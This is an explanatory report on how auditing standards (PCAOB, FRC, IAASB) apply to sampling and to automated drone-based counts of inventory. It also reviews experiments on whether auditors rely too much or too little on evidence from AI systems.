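The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, applies whenever an auditor tests only part of a balance in order to evaluate the whole. Even if software has counted every pen, a person who recounts only 25 of them is taking a sample. The auditor has to project the errors found in that sample to all the items it was drawn from. In the standard's example, an auditor finds overstatements of $3,000 in a sample of 50 items from 1,000 and projects an overstatement of $60,000.

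The auditor then compares the projected misstatement with the tolerable misstatement. A projection of $10,000 against a tolerable $50,000 may be reassuring, but a projection close to the limit may leave too high a risk that the true misstatement exceeds it. The standard leaves the auditor to judge what counts as close. At the feedlot, the projection of 240 is 80% of the tolerable 300, and the interval supports the view that the risk may be too high.

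The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British edition of the international standard, and the Australian standard published by the AUASB also require the auditor to project misstatements. If the sample doesn't give a reasonable basis for a conclusion, the auditor may ask managers to investigate and adjust the records, or may do more testing. The FRC's edition adds that a projection might not be precise enough to determine the amount to record. So the feedlot shouldn't simply change its ledger from 20,400 to 20,160, and its staff would have to find out which pens have the wrong count.

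Both standards also require every item to have a chance of selection, and for statistical sampling the FRC's edition requires that chance to be known. When auditors divide a population into groups, they may project each group's results only to that group, then add the projections together. The PCAOB allows auditors to examine some items in full and sample the rest, so an auditor can still recount all 40 flagged pens to look for errors. The auditor then counts those errors once, without projecting them, and needs a separate sample of the other 160 pens to project the errors there.

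Auditors already use a method similar to DISCount, called value-weighted selection. Each pound in the ledger has the same chance of selection, so a £50,000 machine is 50 times as likely to be selected as a £1,000 one. This directs effort to the items that could be most overstated. It shares DISCount's weakness, because an asset recorded at zero can never be selected.

The standards also restrict what an auditor may leave out of the projection. Suppose the recount matched the software in 14 of the 25 pens, was one animal higher in ten pens and was ten animals higher in the last. The mean difference is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 2, as before. If the auditor treated the last pen as a one-off, counted its ten animals once and projected only the other differences, the estimate would fall to about 20,093. The overstatement would rise to 307, just above the tolerable amount, so whether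 the best estimate is acceptable depends on how the auditor treats that one pen. The FRC's edition describes such exceptions as "extremely rare" and says the auditor must do further work to obtain a high degree of certainty that the error does not represent the rest of the population.

An auditor also can't drop a selected item just because its picture is blurred. If the auditor can't examine the item as planned or by a suitable alternative, the FRC's edition requires them to treat it as a misstatement. Treating a pen of 100 cattle as empty would lower the estimate by about 800 animals, so someone should count the pen in person.

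### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only the uncertainty from recounting 25 pens instead of 200, and is valid only if the recounts are right. If the recounters miss one animal in 100, the true herd is about 20,364 rather than 20,160. The ledger then overstates the herd by only 36, but the true number is above the interval's upper limit of 20,314. More recounts of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting for the missed animals. Reading the ear tags in a few of the 25 pens would show how many animals the recounters miss.

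The standards call this non-sampling risk. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can test every item and still fail to detect a material misstatement, for example by not recognising an error in a document. A recounter who works within the same wrong pen boundary as the software would make a similar mistake, and the difference between the two counts would be zero.

The interval also applies only to the pens in the photographs. As with test counts taken from the count sheets, a sample of recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so *AS 2315* calls for a source that includes them. The photographs can show cattle that are in a pen but not in the ledger, but they can't show cattle in a pen that the drone never flew over. Such a pen had no chance of selection, so it adds nothing to the estimate or the standard error. If the flight missed three pens of 100 cattle each, the feedlot would hold about 20,460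 animals by the same estimate, and the ledger would be 60 too low instead of 240 too high. The FRC's edition requires evidence that the population is complete before the auditor draws a sample. For a drone survey, that means checking the flight path against a plan of the site, and the plan against the site itself.

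## Whether auditors rely on automated results too much or too little

An auditor can rely too much on an automated result by accepting it without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. An auditor can also rely on it too little by dismissing it because a machine produced it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice more than identical advice from a person. The most detailed experiment on auditors found algorithm aversion only in some conditions, while experiments on people searching images have found signs of automation bias. None of these experiments had auditors review an automated count.

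### An AI system that disagrees with the client

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, asked auditors to judge a client's estimate that conflicted with evidence from the auditors' own firm. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when that evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier working version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the design and each group's figures.

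The participants were 170 senior associates from the four largest audit firms, with about four years' experience on average. They played the auditor in charge at an invented bank and reviewed its allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. If the property securing the loans is worth less, the bank has to set aside more. The bank's property appraisals were out of date, so both the bank and the audit firm had updated them for rising prices, but the bank had raised them by more. On the audit firm's figures, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers stood by their method and preferred to make no adjustment.

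About half of the auditors read that the firm's figures came from its human valuation specialists, and the rest read that they came from an AI system called Amadeus. Both groups saw the same figures, and the researchers told both that the source was reasonably accurate and approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank updated the property values. In one version, bank staff used their own judgement, and in the other, the bank applied published price indices to every loan in the same way. The table shows the average adjustment that each group proposed.

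| Source of the firm's evidence | Bank used staff judgement | Bank used price indices |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank had used price indices, auditors with AI evidence proposed 40% of the full $28 million adjustment, compared with 71% for those with human evidence. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance when the bank had used staff judgement.

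The bank had chosen only the two most aggressive of the three price indices that the audit firm examined, though such indices look objective. Auditors rated the bank's evidence as better when it came from indices, whether their own firm's figures came from people or from Amadeus, the AI system. But only the auditors with Amadeus then proposed much smaller adjustments. It seems that only auditors whose figures came from a human specialist defended them against a client whose evidence looked good.

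The result depends partly on which auditors the researchers kept. They dropped 29 who could not identify which version of the case they had read. Twelve of the 29 were in the group with AI evidence and price indices, about a quarter of that group. If all 199 auditors are included, the p-value for the combined effect of source and method, which is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance alone, rises from 0.02 to 0.16. Dropping people who missed the description makes sense because they could not react to it, but losing more people from one group can make the groups differ in other ways. The $8.6 million gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, so some discounting seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

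An auditor who treated a count in the same way could let a serious error through. Suppose the trailer dealer's books list 1,200 trailers and an accurate automated count finds 1,140. If the auditor asked the dealer to correct only 40% of the difference, the dealer would remove 24 trailers from the books. That would leave an overstatement of £360,000, just within the £400,000 the auditor can accept. At 71%, the dealer would remove about 42 trailers, leaving an overstatement of about £180,000. But there is less reason to compromise over trailers than over loan losses, because someone can take the list to the yard and find out which 60 are missing.

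### Systems that learn from new data

Some algorithms keep the same rules until somebody changes them, and others adjust themselves as new data arrives. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested whether this difference affects how much people rely on them. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) had found that people resist algorithms more when outcomes are more uncertain, and Ulla and Commerford suspected that this was because people think algorithms cannot adapt.

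In their first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience assessed an oil and gas company's patent for a drill. The company had already reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system indicated a further reduction of $10.5 million. The researchers described the system as either fixed or able to learn. They also showed the auditors four forecasts of natural gas prices, which either followed similar paths or diverged widely.

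The second experiment used 145 people with business degrees, recruited online and paid $1.75 each. They estimated the patent's value themselves, saw the system's estimate, which was always 20% lower than theirs, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − system's estimate)

The weight is 0 if someone ignores the system and 1 if they adopt its figure.

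| Gas price forecasts | Auditors' adjustment, learning system | Auditors' adjustment, fixed system | Weight of advice, learning system | Weight of advice, fixed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More uncertain | $6.59 million | $4.97 million | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Less uncertain | $5.74 million | $6.73 million | 0.62 | 0.64 |

In both experiments, people relied more on the learning system only when prices were uncertain. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The p-value for the combined effect was 0.04 in each experiment, but the tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 level on a two-sided test.

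The pattern also arose differently in the two experiments, with uncertainty mainly reducing the auditors' reliance on the fixed system but increasing the online participants' reliance on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that people who have made their own estimate feel attached to it and give it up only for a system that seems particularly well suited to the task.

Even at the lowest average weight, 0.62, people moved more than halfway to the system's figure on average, so they were not refusing to use it. But the experiment had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have given a person's advice more weight. It also had no correct value for the patent, so nobody can say whether 0.62 was too high or too low.

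Gies College of Business (2025), where Ulla teaches, concludes that how a firm describes a system's adaptability affects how much people trust and rely on it. It advises firms to be open about adaptability, uncertainty and human oversight. The description would probably matter little when counting trailers in a clear photograph of a yard, because there is little uncertainty about what a trailer looks like. It could matter more for cattle in long grass or under trees. A firm should still be wary of using the word "learning" to win auditors over, because it would make them more likely to accept wrong counts as well as right ones.

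### Whether the power to correct raises trust

The auditors in the bank experiment could decide how much of the evidence from Amadeus to use, but they could not change it. Reviewers of an automated count can usually change the count, and several studies suggest that this kind of control makes people more willing to use a tool.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people predict how well students would do. Participants preferred their own predictions to an algorithm's even after learning that the algorithm was consistently more accurate. In later work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people judged the algorithm more favourably when they could modify it even slightly, according to *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Westphal and colleagues, in which people who could adjust a system's recommendations trusted it more and followed it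 more often.

Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) brought the question into auditing in *Control issues*. They studied how giving input to an AI system affects auditors' reliance on it when they estimate an asset's fair value, meaning what it would sell for. They also looked at locus of control, the degree to which people believe that events depend on their own actions. An auditor who believes this strongly might value the chance to give input more than one who thinks their actions make little difference.

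Correcting the software's output differs somewhat from giving it input. An auditor who draws the boundary of the yard or chooses the confidence threshold does so before the software counts, while one who deletes a box from a shadow has just seen the software make a mistake. Dietvorst's 2015 work suggests that seeing mistakes reduces trust, and the later work suggests that being able to fix them increases it. Both would happen when an auditor reviews a count, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

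The mistakes reviewers see are mostly false counts, because missed trailers have no boxes. In the earlier example of a yard with 1,200 trailers, the lowest threshold produced 70 false counts among 1,260 boxes, so a reviewer would find a mistake in about one box in 18. The highest threshold produced only five among 1,115 boxes, or one in 223. The software would look almost perfect at that threshold, although it misses 90 trailers and its total is 85 too low. A firm that set the threshold by asking reviewers which version they trusted could easily choose the version that is hardest to correct.

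Trusting a count more after correcting it is useful only if the correction was thorough. A reviewer who has deleted four shadows that were counted as animals in a pen may feel that the count is now their own and stop looking. But removing false counts without finding the missed animals can make the total less accurate, because the two errors offset each other. The studies of control measured how people judged and used algorithms, but an audit firm would also need to know whether reviewers who can edit a count leave fewer errors in it.

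Control can also help by making people feel responsible for a result. Auditors often use data tests that colleagues or a central team developed. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues ran an experiment in which a data test turned up a warning sign of fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test responded less sceptically than those who had developed it, which the researchers attribute to a weaker sense of ownership.

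Those auditors gave too little weight to a tool's warning and so were too easy on the client. Something similar could happen with a count. If head office chose the drone, the detector and the threshold, a local auditor who gets a total 60 trailers below the books may assume the software is wrong. An auditor who had helped to set up the flight might be quicker to ask the client about the missing trailers.

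*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* distinguishes direct control, in which users adjust a system themselves, from arrangements in which a supervisor must approve its output. An audit usually combines the two, since a junior auditor edits the marks and a manager approves the count. The manager may trust the total because a colleague has corrected it, without knowing how carefully that colleague searched for missed trailers.

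### Confidence, supervisors and motivation

Auditors may resist AI partly because it reminds them of a skill they lack. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes research on experienced auditors who are unfamiliar with AI and may be less inclined to accept information from it. In self-affirmation exercises, people reflect on something they value or do well so that a challenge to their abilities feels less threatening.

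Illinois CPA Society's *Digital Exclusives 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors ranked their own skills, consistently putting advanced data analytics and IT among the weakest. They then wrote about the importance of either their weakest or their strongest skills. Next, they assessed the discount rate that a client's managers had used to convert future income into a present value. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist always pointed this out, but the researchers varied how heavily the specialist relied on AI. They found that self-affirmation helped auditors use the AI-supported advice.

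In this task the specialist was always right, so anything that made auditors listen more would improve their judgement. The exercise might also make them listen more to a specialist who was wrong. Its value for counting is uncertain, because an auditor who feels weak in IT can still tell a trailer from a shed. It may be more useful where auditors must rely on a calculation they can't follow, such as the volume of a coal heap.

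Pressure from supervisors can affect how auditors use a tool, even if they trust it. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment with 84 auditors recruited through one researcher's professional contacts. The auditors made a preliminary judgement on whether a client had valued one of its business units reasonably. Those who considered their tools more sophisticated were more likely to lean towards what they believed their supervisors wanted.

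A sophisticated tool may help auditors justify a convenient answer. Suppose a manager wants to finish the inventory work by Friday, and the automated count is close to the dealer's books. The reviewer could accept the count and cite the software's accuracy, with little fear of criticism. If the manager were looking for a shortfall, the same reviewer might cite the same software to support a low count. Extra training in the tool would not solve this problem, because the reviewer is responding to the manager's wishes, not misunderstanding the software.

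Automation may also change how hard auditors work. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes an experiment on this question. It uses self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they feel competent and have some choice in their work. The paper is a registered report proposal, in which researchers submit their predictions and methods for review before collecting data, so it offers a reason for concern but no findings.

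If a good detector leaves someone reviewing photographs nothing to do in nine pens out of ten, the job is dull, and the reviewer has little reason to search the tenth pen carefully. Counting some pens without the software would make the work more varied and keep the reviewer in practice.

Practice matters because people can lose skills they stop using. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) builds on a theory of when professionals rely on intelligent systems and when that reliance succeeds or fails. Much of the research testing the theory has examined whether reliance harms decisions or causes deskilling, the gradual loss of expertise among people who leave the work to a system. In the small trial with six flocks of sheep, the most practised counters were the most accurate. If auditors stop counting by hand, their firms may lose the people best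 able to notice the software's errors.

### When people accept too much

The evidence of automation bias most relevant to counting comes from other kinds of image search. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, untrained readers who saw the software's marks before searching missed more cancers, mainly when a mark was in the wrong place. Auditors reviewing a yard would recognise their target more easily than those readers did, but both tasks involve searching for something the software has not marked.

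In a study by Penquitt and colleagues, suggested answers hardly influenced people who were naming objects in street scenes. Reviewers may therefore be better at rejecting a wrong box than at noticing a missing one. If so, automation bias in counting would mostly consist of reviewers failing to add items the software missed.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested a task close to counting from a photograph, in which members of the public guessed a person's weight from a picture and then saw advice. People relied more on the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. But people know they are poor at guessing weight from a photograph and cannot check their answer by looking longer, whereas an auditor counting 55 vehicles can check the count that way.

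Moving towards an algorithm's answer is sensible if the algorithm is more accurate than the person, so greater reliance on a machine is not necessarily automation bias. To show automation bias, an experiment needs cases in which the machine is wrong and the person has a fair chance of noticing. Kunar's experiment included such cases, but the experiments on estimates did not. According to the bank study, regulators have worried that auditors rely too much on new technology, but have also criticised them for ignoring human specialists. These concerns could both be justified, since they involve different sources and tasks.

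### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the auditor in the bank experiment had two numbers, one from the client and one from the audit firm, and had to choose one or settle somewhere between them. Giving less weight to Amadeus therefore meant giving more to the bank. The mammogram experiment had no client, only a picture and the software's marks, and it was easiest to agree with the software.

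Auditors could show automation bias when an automated inventory count matches the client's books and algorithm aversion when it doesn't. If the count is close to the books, the auditor would have to reject both the client's figure and the software's to find an error. If the count is well below the books, the client has a reason to dispute it, and the auditor may start to look for faults in the software.

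That combination would favour the company's figures. Suppose the dealer's books list 1,200 trailers, but 60 are missing. If the software makes 60 false counts and misses nothing, its total matches the books, and the auditor may accept the wrong number. If the software makes no mistakes, its total is 60 below the books, and the auditor may reject it even though it is correct.

Subjectivity also matters, but the studies use the idea in two ways. The task in the bank experiment was always subjective, because nobody can know the right allowance for loan losses in advance. The experiment varied how objective the client's inputs looked, and auditors discounted the AI system when those inputs looked more objective. The dealer's records would look very objective, since they give a serial number for every trailer. If the software doesn't count a trailer listed in the ledger, the serial number may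 persuade an auditor that the software missed it, even though the number doesn't prove that the trailer exists.

Aversion persists even when the task has a correct answer. In Dietvorst's 2015 study, the researchers compared both sets of predictions with the students' actual results. The people making the predictions could not see those results in advance, whereas an auditor can see most of the trailers in the photograph. Aversion may depend more on whether people can check the answer while making the decision than on whether a correct answer exists.

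Experience with AI could make auditors rely on it more or less. They might become less careful after a hundred good counts. They might also lose confidence after one bad count because, according to some research cited in the working paper, people may expect computers to be perfect and judge them more harshly than people for a mistake. Only 4% of the auditors in the bank experiment had worked with AI on an audit, and the effect may change as such systems become familiar, according to the paper. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to auditors who now use these tools every week.

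The need to justify a decision may also affect how much people rely on automated results. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examined whether managers treat algorithmic and human advice differently depending on whether they are making an operating decision, such as how many trailers to order, or a reporting decision about what goes into the accounts. The study also varied the stated accuracy of the advice. Auditors must be able to justify nearly everything they do, so findings on people who don't have to justify their decisions, such as online volunteers, may not apply to them.

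### Persuading the company

An auditor who accepts a low automated count still has to get the company to correct its books. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2024) point out in *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* that AI can improve financial reporting only if managers use the information it produces. They studied how financial executives respond when auditors use AI to help propose adjustments. According to Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting*, the response depends on whether the executives' own company also uses AI.

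Auditors seem to anticipate this problem. In the bank experiment, auditors with evidence from the AI system thought they had less chance of persuading managers to adjust than auditors with evidence from human specialists did. The group with AI evidence still made smaller adjustments after the researchers allowed for this difference. In a real audit, though, an auditor who expects a long argument has more reason to settle for a smaller correction than a participant in an experiment does.

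A company that flies its own drones would find it hard to object to the auditor's use of one, but it might object to the auditor's settings, for instance by arguing that the threshold was too high. With a count, the two sides need not argue for long about whose software is better, because the auditor can list the serial numbers nobody has found and ask the dealer to show where those trailers are. If the dealer produces a delivery note for ten of them, the auditor can check those ten separately.

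### From estimates to counts

The bank and patent experiments are a better guide to stockpiles than to trailers, because no one can see how many tonnes of coal are in a heap, and two competent surveyors can reasonably disagree about its base and density. For the 170,000-tonne heap in the earlier example, a 5% disagreement over density changes the estimate by about 8,500 tonnes, and looking at the photographs again will not settle it. If the company's figure comes from a surveyor and the auditor's comes from software, the auditor is in much the same position as the participants in the bank experiment.

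The amount of explanation that comes with a result may also affect how much auditors rely on it. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, predict that vague explanations lead auditors to rely more on human specialists than on systems. They argue that when auditors have little detail to consider, they fall back on simple cues such as whether the source is a person.

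A detector that draws a box round every trailer gives a very specific explanation of its total, while a density estimate of 412.6 cattle or a single volume for a heap explains very little. If the prediction is right, auditors would be most likely to discount automated results when they are least able to check them. A firm could respond by showing how the count varies across the picture, or how the tonnage changes with the assumed density.

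When the software draws boxes, a reviewer can rely on it both too much and too little in the same picture. In the yard of 1,200 trailers, at the middle threshold, the software draws 1,200 boxes, 30 of them false, and misses 30 trailers. Suppose the reviewer deletes ten false boxes and 15 correct ones, and adds nothing. The total falls to 1,175. The reviewer has accepted two-thirds of the false boxes and overlooked every trailer the software missed, but someone who saw only the total would conclude that the reviewer had slightly distrusted the software. A single measure such as the weight of advice would hide this mix of too much and too little reliance.

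An experiment in which researchers know the true count could distinguish relying too much on automated results from relying too little. They could record every trailer in a yard, photograph it, and draw boxes around the trailers in the photograph, then add some false boxes and remove some correct ones. Half of the auditors would be told that software had drawn the boxes, and half that a colleague had. Auditors would be relying on the boxes too much where they kept false ones or failed to restore missing ones, and too little where they deleted correct ones. If both groups made the same errors, the cause would be the difficulty of checking someone else's marks rather than the auditors' attitude to machines.

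The researchers could then show some auditors the dealer's ledger before the review, with a figure that either matches the software's total or is 60 higher. If those auditors searched for missed trailers more thoroughly when the ledger figure was higher, the difference would show how much of the problem comes from the client's number. The experiment would also be more useful if the auditors already worked with counting software and did the review at their usual speed, with a manager waiting for the result.

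## What auditing standards require before a count can support an opinion

Auditing standards set out what evidence an opinion needs, so an auditor can't accept or discount an automated count at will. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with small changes. The PCAOB has its own standards. Neither board's inventory standard bans automated counts or sets a maximum error rate for them. The examples below apply both sets of standards to the same trailer dealer and feedlot, although usually only one set would apply to a real company's audit.

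### Attending the count

ISA 501 is the international standard on inventory. In the UK edition, issued by the FRC, an auditor whose client has material inventory must obtain evidence of its existence and condition by attending the company's count, unless that is impracticable. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland, the standard requires every step of a traditional stock count, in which the auditor evaluates managers' instructions, observes the staff, inspects the inventory, makes test counts and then checks the final records. The AUASB's *Compiled Auditing Standard* (2023) sets the same inventory requirements in Australia.

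Under the PCAOB's AS 2510, an auditor who gives an opinion without observing the inventory has "the burden of justifying the opinion expressed". When a company relies solely on a physical count, the auditor ordinarily has to be present and judge how well the counting works. If the company keeps good running records and regularly compares them with physical counts, the auditor can observe a count during or after the year being audited.

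If a company uses a method reliable enough to make a full annual count unnecessary, such as counting a statistical sample, the auditor has to establish that the method gives substantially the same result as counting every item. This rule is the closest AS 2510 comes to an accuracy requirement, and it arguably applies to a company that replaces its count teams with a drone. The standard sets no numerical threshold for "substantially the same". The medium detector that O'Brien trained has a net error of 2.8%, so without correction it would probably fail at the feedlot, where the auditor can accept about 1.5%.

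An auditor cannot skip attending a count merely to save money. Under ISA 501, as reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, attendance may be impracticable if the location threatens the auditor's safety, but not because of general inconvenience. Difficulty, time and cost do not justify omitting a procedure that has no alternative. If attendance is impracticable, the auditor must look for other evidence, such as documents showing that the company later sold particular items it had bought before the count. If that also fails, the auditor must modify the opinion.

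AS 2510 is stricter. It always requires some physical counts of goods in the company's own possession, so sales documents alone would not be enough.

A snowstorm on the day of the count is easier to deal with, because the auditor can count on another day and test the transactions between the two dates. Suppose the auditor counts 1,150 trailers on 10 January, and the dealer has received 20 and delivered 70 to customers since the year end. The dealer therefore had 1,150 − 20 + 70 = 1,200 trailers at the year end.

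Auditors follow separate rules for goods stored in someone else's warehouse. If a dealer keeps 200 trailers at a port, for example, the auditor would ordinarily ask the port operator to confirm the number in writing. If those trailers are a significant share of the dealer's assets, AS 2510 requires at least one further procedure, such as observing a count there or obtaining an accountant's report on the operator's controls.

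### A drone or a video link instead of a visit

AS 2510 does not mention drones, video links or counting software, and the 2009 text of ISA 501 predates the first audit trials of drones by several years. Canada's auditing standard-setter, the AASB (2024), lists "clarifying the use of remote observation" among the issues it discussed during the revision of ISA 500, which suggests that the existing wording is unclear. An auditor who wants to use a drone or a video link therefore has to consider each duty separately.

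An auditor's own drone is best used for test counts, because it can cover the whole yard instead of just 25 trailers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, testing every item might be appropriate when, for example, the auditor can automate the procedure effectively.

AS 1105 defines observation as looking at a process that other people perform. A drone flown over a dealer's yard films the trailers rather than the staff filling in count sheets, so it does not observe the dealer's count. If the staff count badly, the footage may show that their total is wrong but not why. The auditor would still have to read the count instructions and watch some of the counting.

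Photographs only partly satisfy the duty to inspect. AS 1105 uses "inspection" both for physically examining an asset and for examining information, so an auditor who studies a photograph of a trailer has inspected information about the trailer but has not physically examined it. ISA 501 requires evidence of the inventory's condition as well as its existence, and a photograph taken from 30 metres may show a caved-in roof but not a rusted floor.

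A live video link is better for observation. The auditor can watch the count teams and ask the person holding the camera to go to an item picked at random by serial number. But an employee with the camera can avoid the empty bays or film the same pallets twice. The PCAOB also warns that people may behave differently when observed, and that observation is evidence only of what happened at that moment. A colleague from a nearby office could hold the camera instead, but then someone from the audit firm is attending in person anyway.

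The safest reading is that the auditor should both attend the count and fly the drone. An auditor in the yard during the flight is present at the count and can watch the teams, look under a few trailers and collect the files from the drone. A flight without a visit is easiest to defend where the site is dangerous, such as an unstable coal heap. There it is an alternative procedure under ISA 501, and stronger than most because it produces a measurement.

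An American auditor could reasonably argue that counting trailers in fresh photographs is "making" a physical count. But the PCAOB describes the requirements in AS 2510 as some of its oldest, and they were written for people with count sheets. An auditor who relies on this argument alone cannot be sure that an inspector will agree.

### Enough evidence, and good enough

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, and the PCAOB's AS 1105 both require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to quantity, and the auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a material error is higher and less corroboration when the evidence is better. The PCAOB adds that more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if every photograph leaves out the ground behind a workshop, adding more photographs that also leave it out will not reveal trailers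 parked there.

Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, which depends on its relevance and reliability. Relevance depends partly on how the auditor designs the test, such as whether it starts from the list or from the pictures. It also depends on timing and detail. A photograph from March is weak evidence of what was there in December, and a total of 1,140 can show that 60 trailers are missing but not which ones.

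The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. AS 1105 generally ranks independent sources above the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above indirect evidence, and original documents above copies or conversions. The company's information is more reliable when its controls over that information work. By this ranking, photographs that the auditor copies from the drone's memory card are more reliable than the same photographs in an email from the dealer's finance director. By analogy, the original photographs are more reliable than a stitched image, because stitching can leave ghost images of anything that moved.

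This ranking is based on the source of the evidence, not the accuracy of the software. If an auditor runs a poor detector on excellent photographs, the count is wrong even though it is direct and independent evidence. The auditor therefore needs evidence of how the detector performs in a yard like this one, and AS 1105 gives no method for measuring that.

Auditors do not have to be experts in detecting forged documents, but if something suggests that a document is not authentic, they have to change their procedures or add new ones. For example, an auditor who noticed in an aerial image that the shadows of one row of trailers pointed a different way from the others would have good reason to order another flight.

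When two pieces of evidence conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to perform the procedures needed to resolve the inconsistency. A partial adjustment like those in the bank experiment would not meet this requirement.

### The unfinished revision of the international standards

The IAASB has been revising ISA 500 for several years and first consulted on a new version in October 2022. FM magazine's *IAASB seeks comments on revised audit evidence standard* reported that the board's chair cited the increasing role of technology as one reason for the change. The comment letters raised many questions about technology. According to the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026), people wanted clearer definitions of the technology-related terms in the standards. One unclear term was "automated tools and techniques", which could cover a drone with a detector or only a spreadsheet.

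The board has since combined this work with revisions of two related standards. It approved the three drafts unanimously in June 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026) and published them on 5 August (IAASB, 2026). The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, so the revised ISA 500 is still a proposal in December 2026 and auditors continue to apply the existing standard. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and puts more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final version.

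The revision of ISA 501 matters more for counting but is further behind. The IAASB discussed the first full draft of the new inventory requirements in September 2026 and scheduled an exposure draft for its December meeting. If the board approves that draft, consultation will open in February 2027, and the final standard is due in the first quarter of 2028. The IAASB wants the revision to cover how companies and auditors use technology, so any rules on drones and remote attendance will most likely appear there, too late for an auditor counting trailers at the end of 2026.

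### American rules on technology-assisted analysis

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) changed its standards on evidence and on responding to risk. The changes apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year ends on 31 December, the 2026 audit is the first under the new rules.

The amendments concern technology-assisted analysis, the use of technology-based tools to analyse electronic information. The PCAOB mostly had data analytics in mind, such as software that matches every invoice to a shipment. Its research found that some auditors avoided these tools because they were unsure of the rules, and its inspectors found others who used them without properly checking the company's data or following up the results. The board says the amendments do not address issues specific to artificial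 intelligence, or how firms decide whether a tool is suitable.

The PCAOB's examples are about transactions, but the wording of the rules is broad enough to include counts from photographs. A digital photograph is information in electronic form. The PCAOB defines a tool as specialised software that analyses information used as evidence or produces information that helps auditors make judgements, and a detector does both. Some of the new requirements apply whether or not the auditor uses any technology. An auditor should therefore assume that the rules cover automated counts.

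#### Following up flagged items

Suppose an auditor matches the detector's boxes to the dealer's list and finds 60 listed trailers with no box and 15 boxes that match nothing on the list. Under the amended AS 2301, the US standard on responding to risk, investigating these 75 items is part of the test. The auditor has to determine whether they indicate, individually or together, errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls. If the 15 unmatched boxes are customers' trailers in for repair, the inventory figure correctly excludes them. If 40 of the 60 trailers without boxes left in December but clerks entered the sales in January, the accounts are wrong and the dealer's cutoff procedures probably are too.

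The auditor may group items that have a common cause. The PCAOB gives the example of differences between invoices and payments that all result from exchange rates. The 40 late sales could form a group, but the auditor would have to trace the remaining 20 trailers one by one if they had no common cause. Commenters asked whether auditors could test a sample of the flagged items, and the board left this to the auditor's judgement.

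Commenters also asked whether an analysis that flags nothing is enough evidence on its own. The board would not give a general answer, but suggested that an auditor who matches the company's invoices to its shipments may also need to examine documents from outside the company. The same caution makes sense for counts, because comparing only totals flags nothing when false counts offset missing trailers.

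For significant risks, which include fraud, American auditors have to perform tests of details, which are procedures applied to the items in an account. Matching each box to a serial number clearly qualifies. Comparing two totals is harder to classify because it does not check any particular trailer, so an auditor who suspects fraud should not rely on it.

An auditor who tests only selected items, such as the feedlot's 40 low-confidence pens, also has to consider whether the other pens contain a material error. If there is a reasonable possibility that they do, the auditor has to test them as well.

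#### Using one flight for several purposes

An auditor could use the same flight to identify pens that look unusual and to test how many cattle exist. The amended AS 1105 allows this if the procedure achieves each of its objectives. Pictures from a quick, low-resolution flight may be good enough to pick out pens for closer attention but too blurred for a count, in which case the auditor would need better pictures to count the cattle.

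The PCAOB's first draft required the auditor to design a procedure for every purpose it would serve. Several commenters objected that auditors often find further uses for their results afterwards, and the board removed that wording. An auditor who photographed a yard from the air to count trailers, and then noticed 30 without wheels, can therefore also use the photographs as evidence of the trailers' condition. But someone would have to look at those trailers more closely to value them.

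### Photographs that pass through the company

The most disputed change, paragraph .10A of AS 1105, covers electronic information, such as purchase orders and shipping documents, that a company received from an outside source and then gave to its auditor. It would apply, for example, if the dealer hired a drone firm, received photographs and a count of 1,200, and emailed both to the auditor.

The auditor has to understand where the files came from and how the company received, stored and processed them, including any changes it made. The auditor then either tests whether the company modified the files and evaluates the effect, or tests the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing them.

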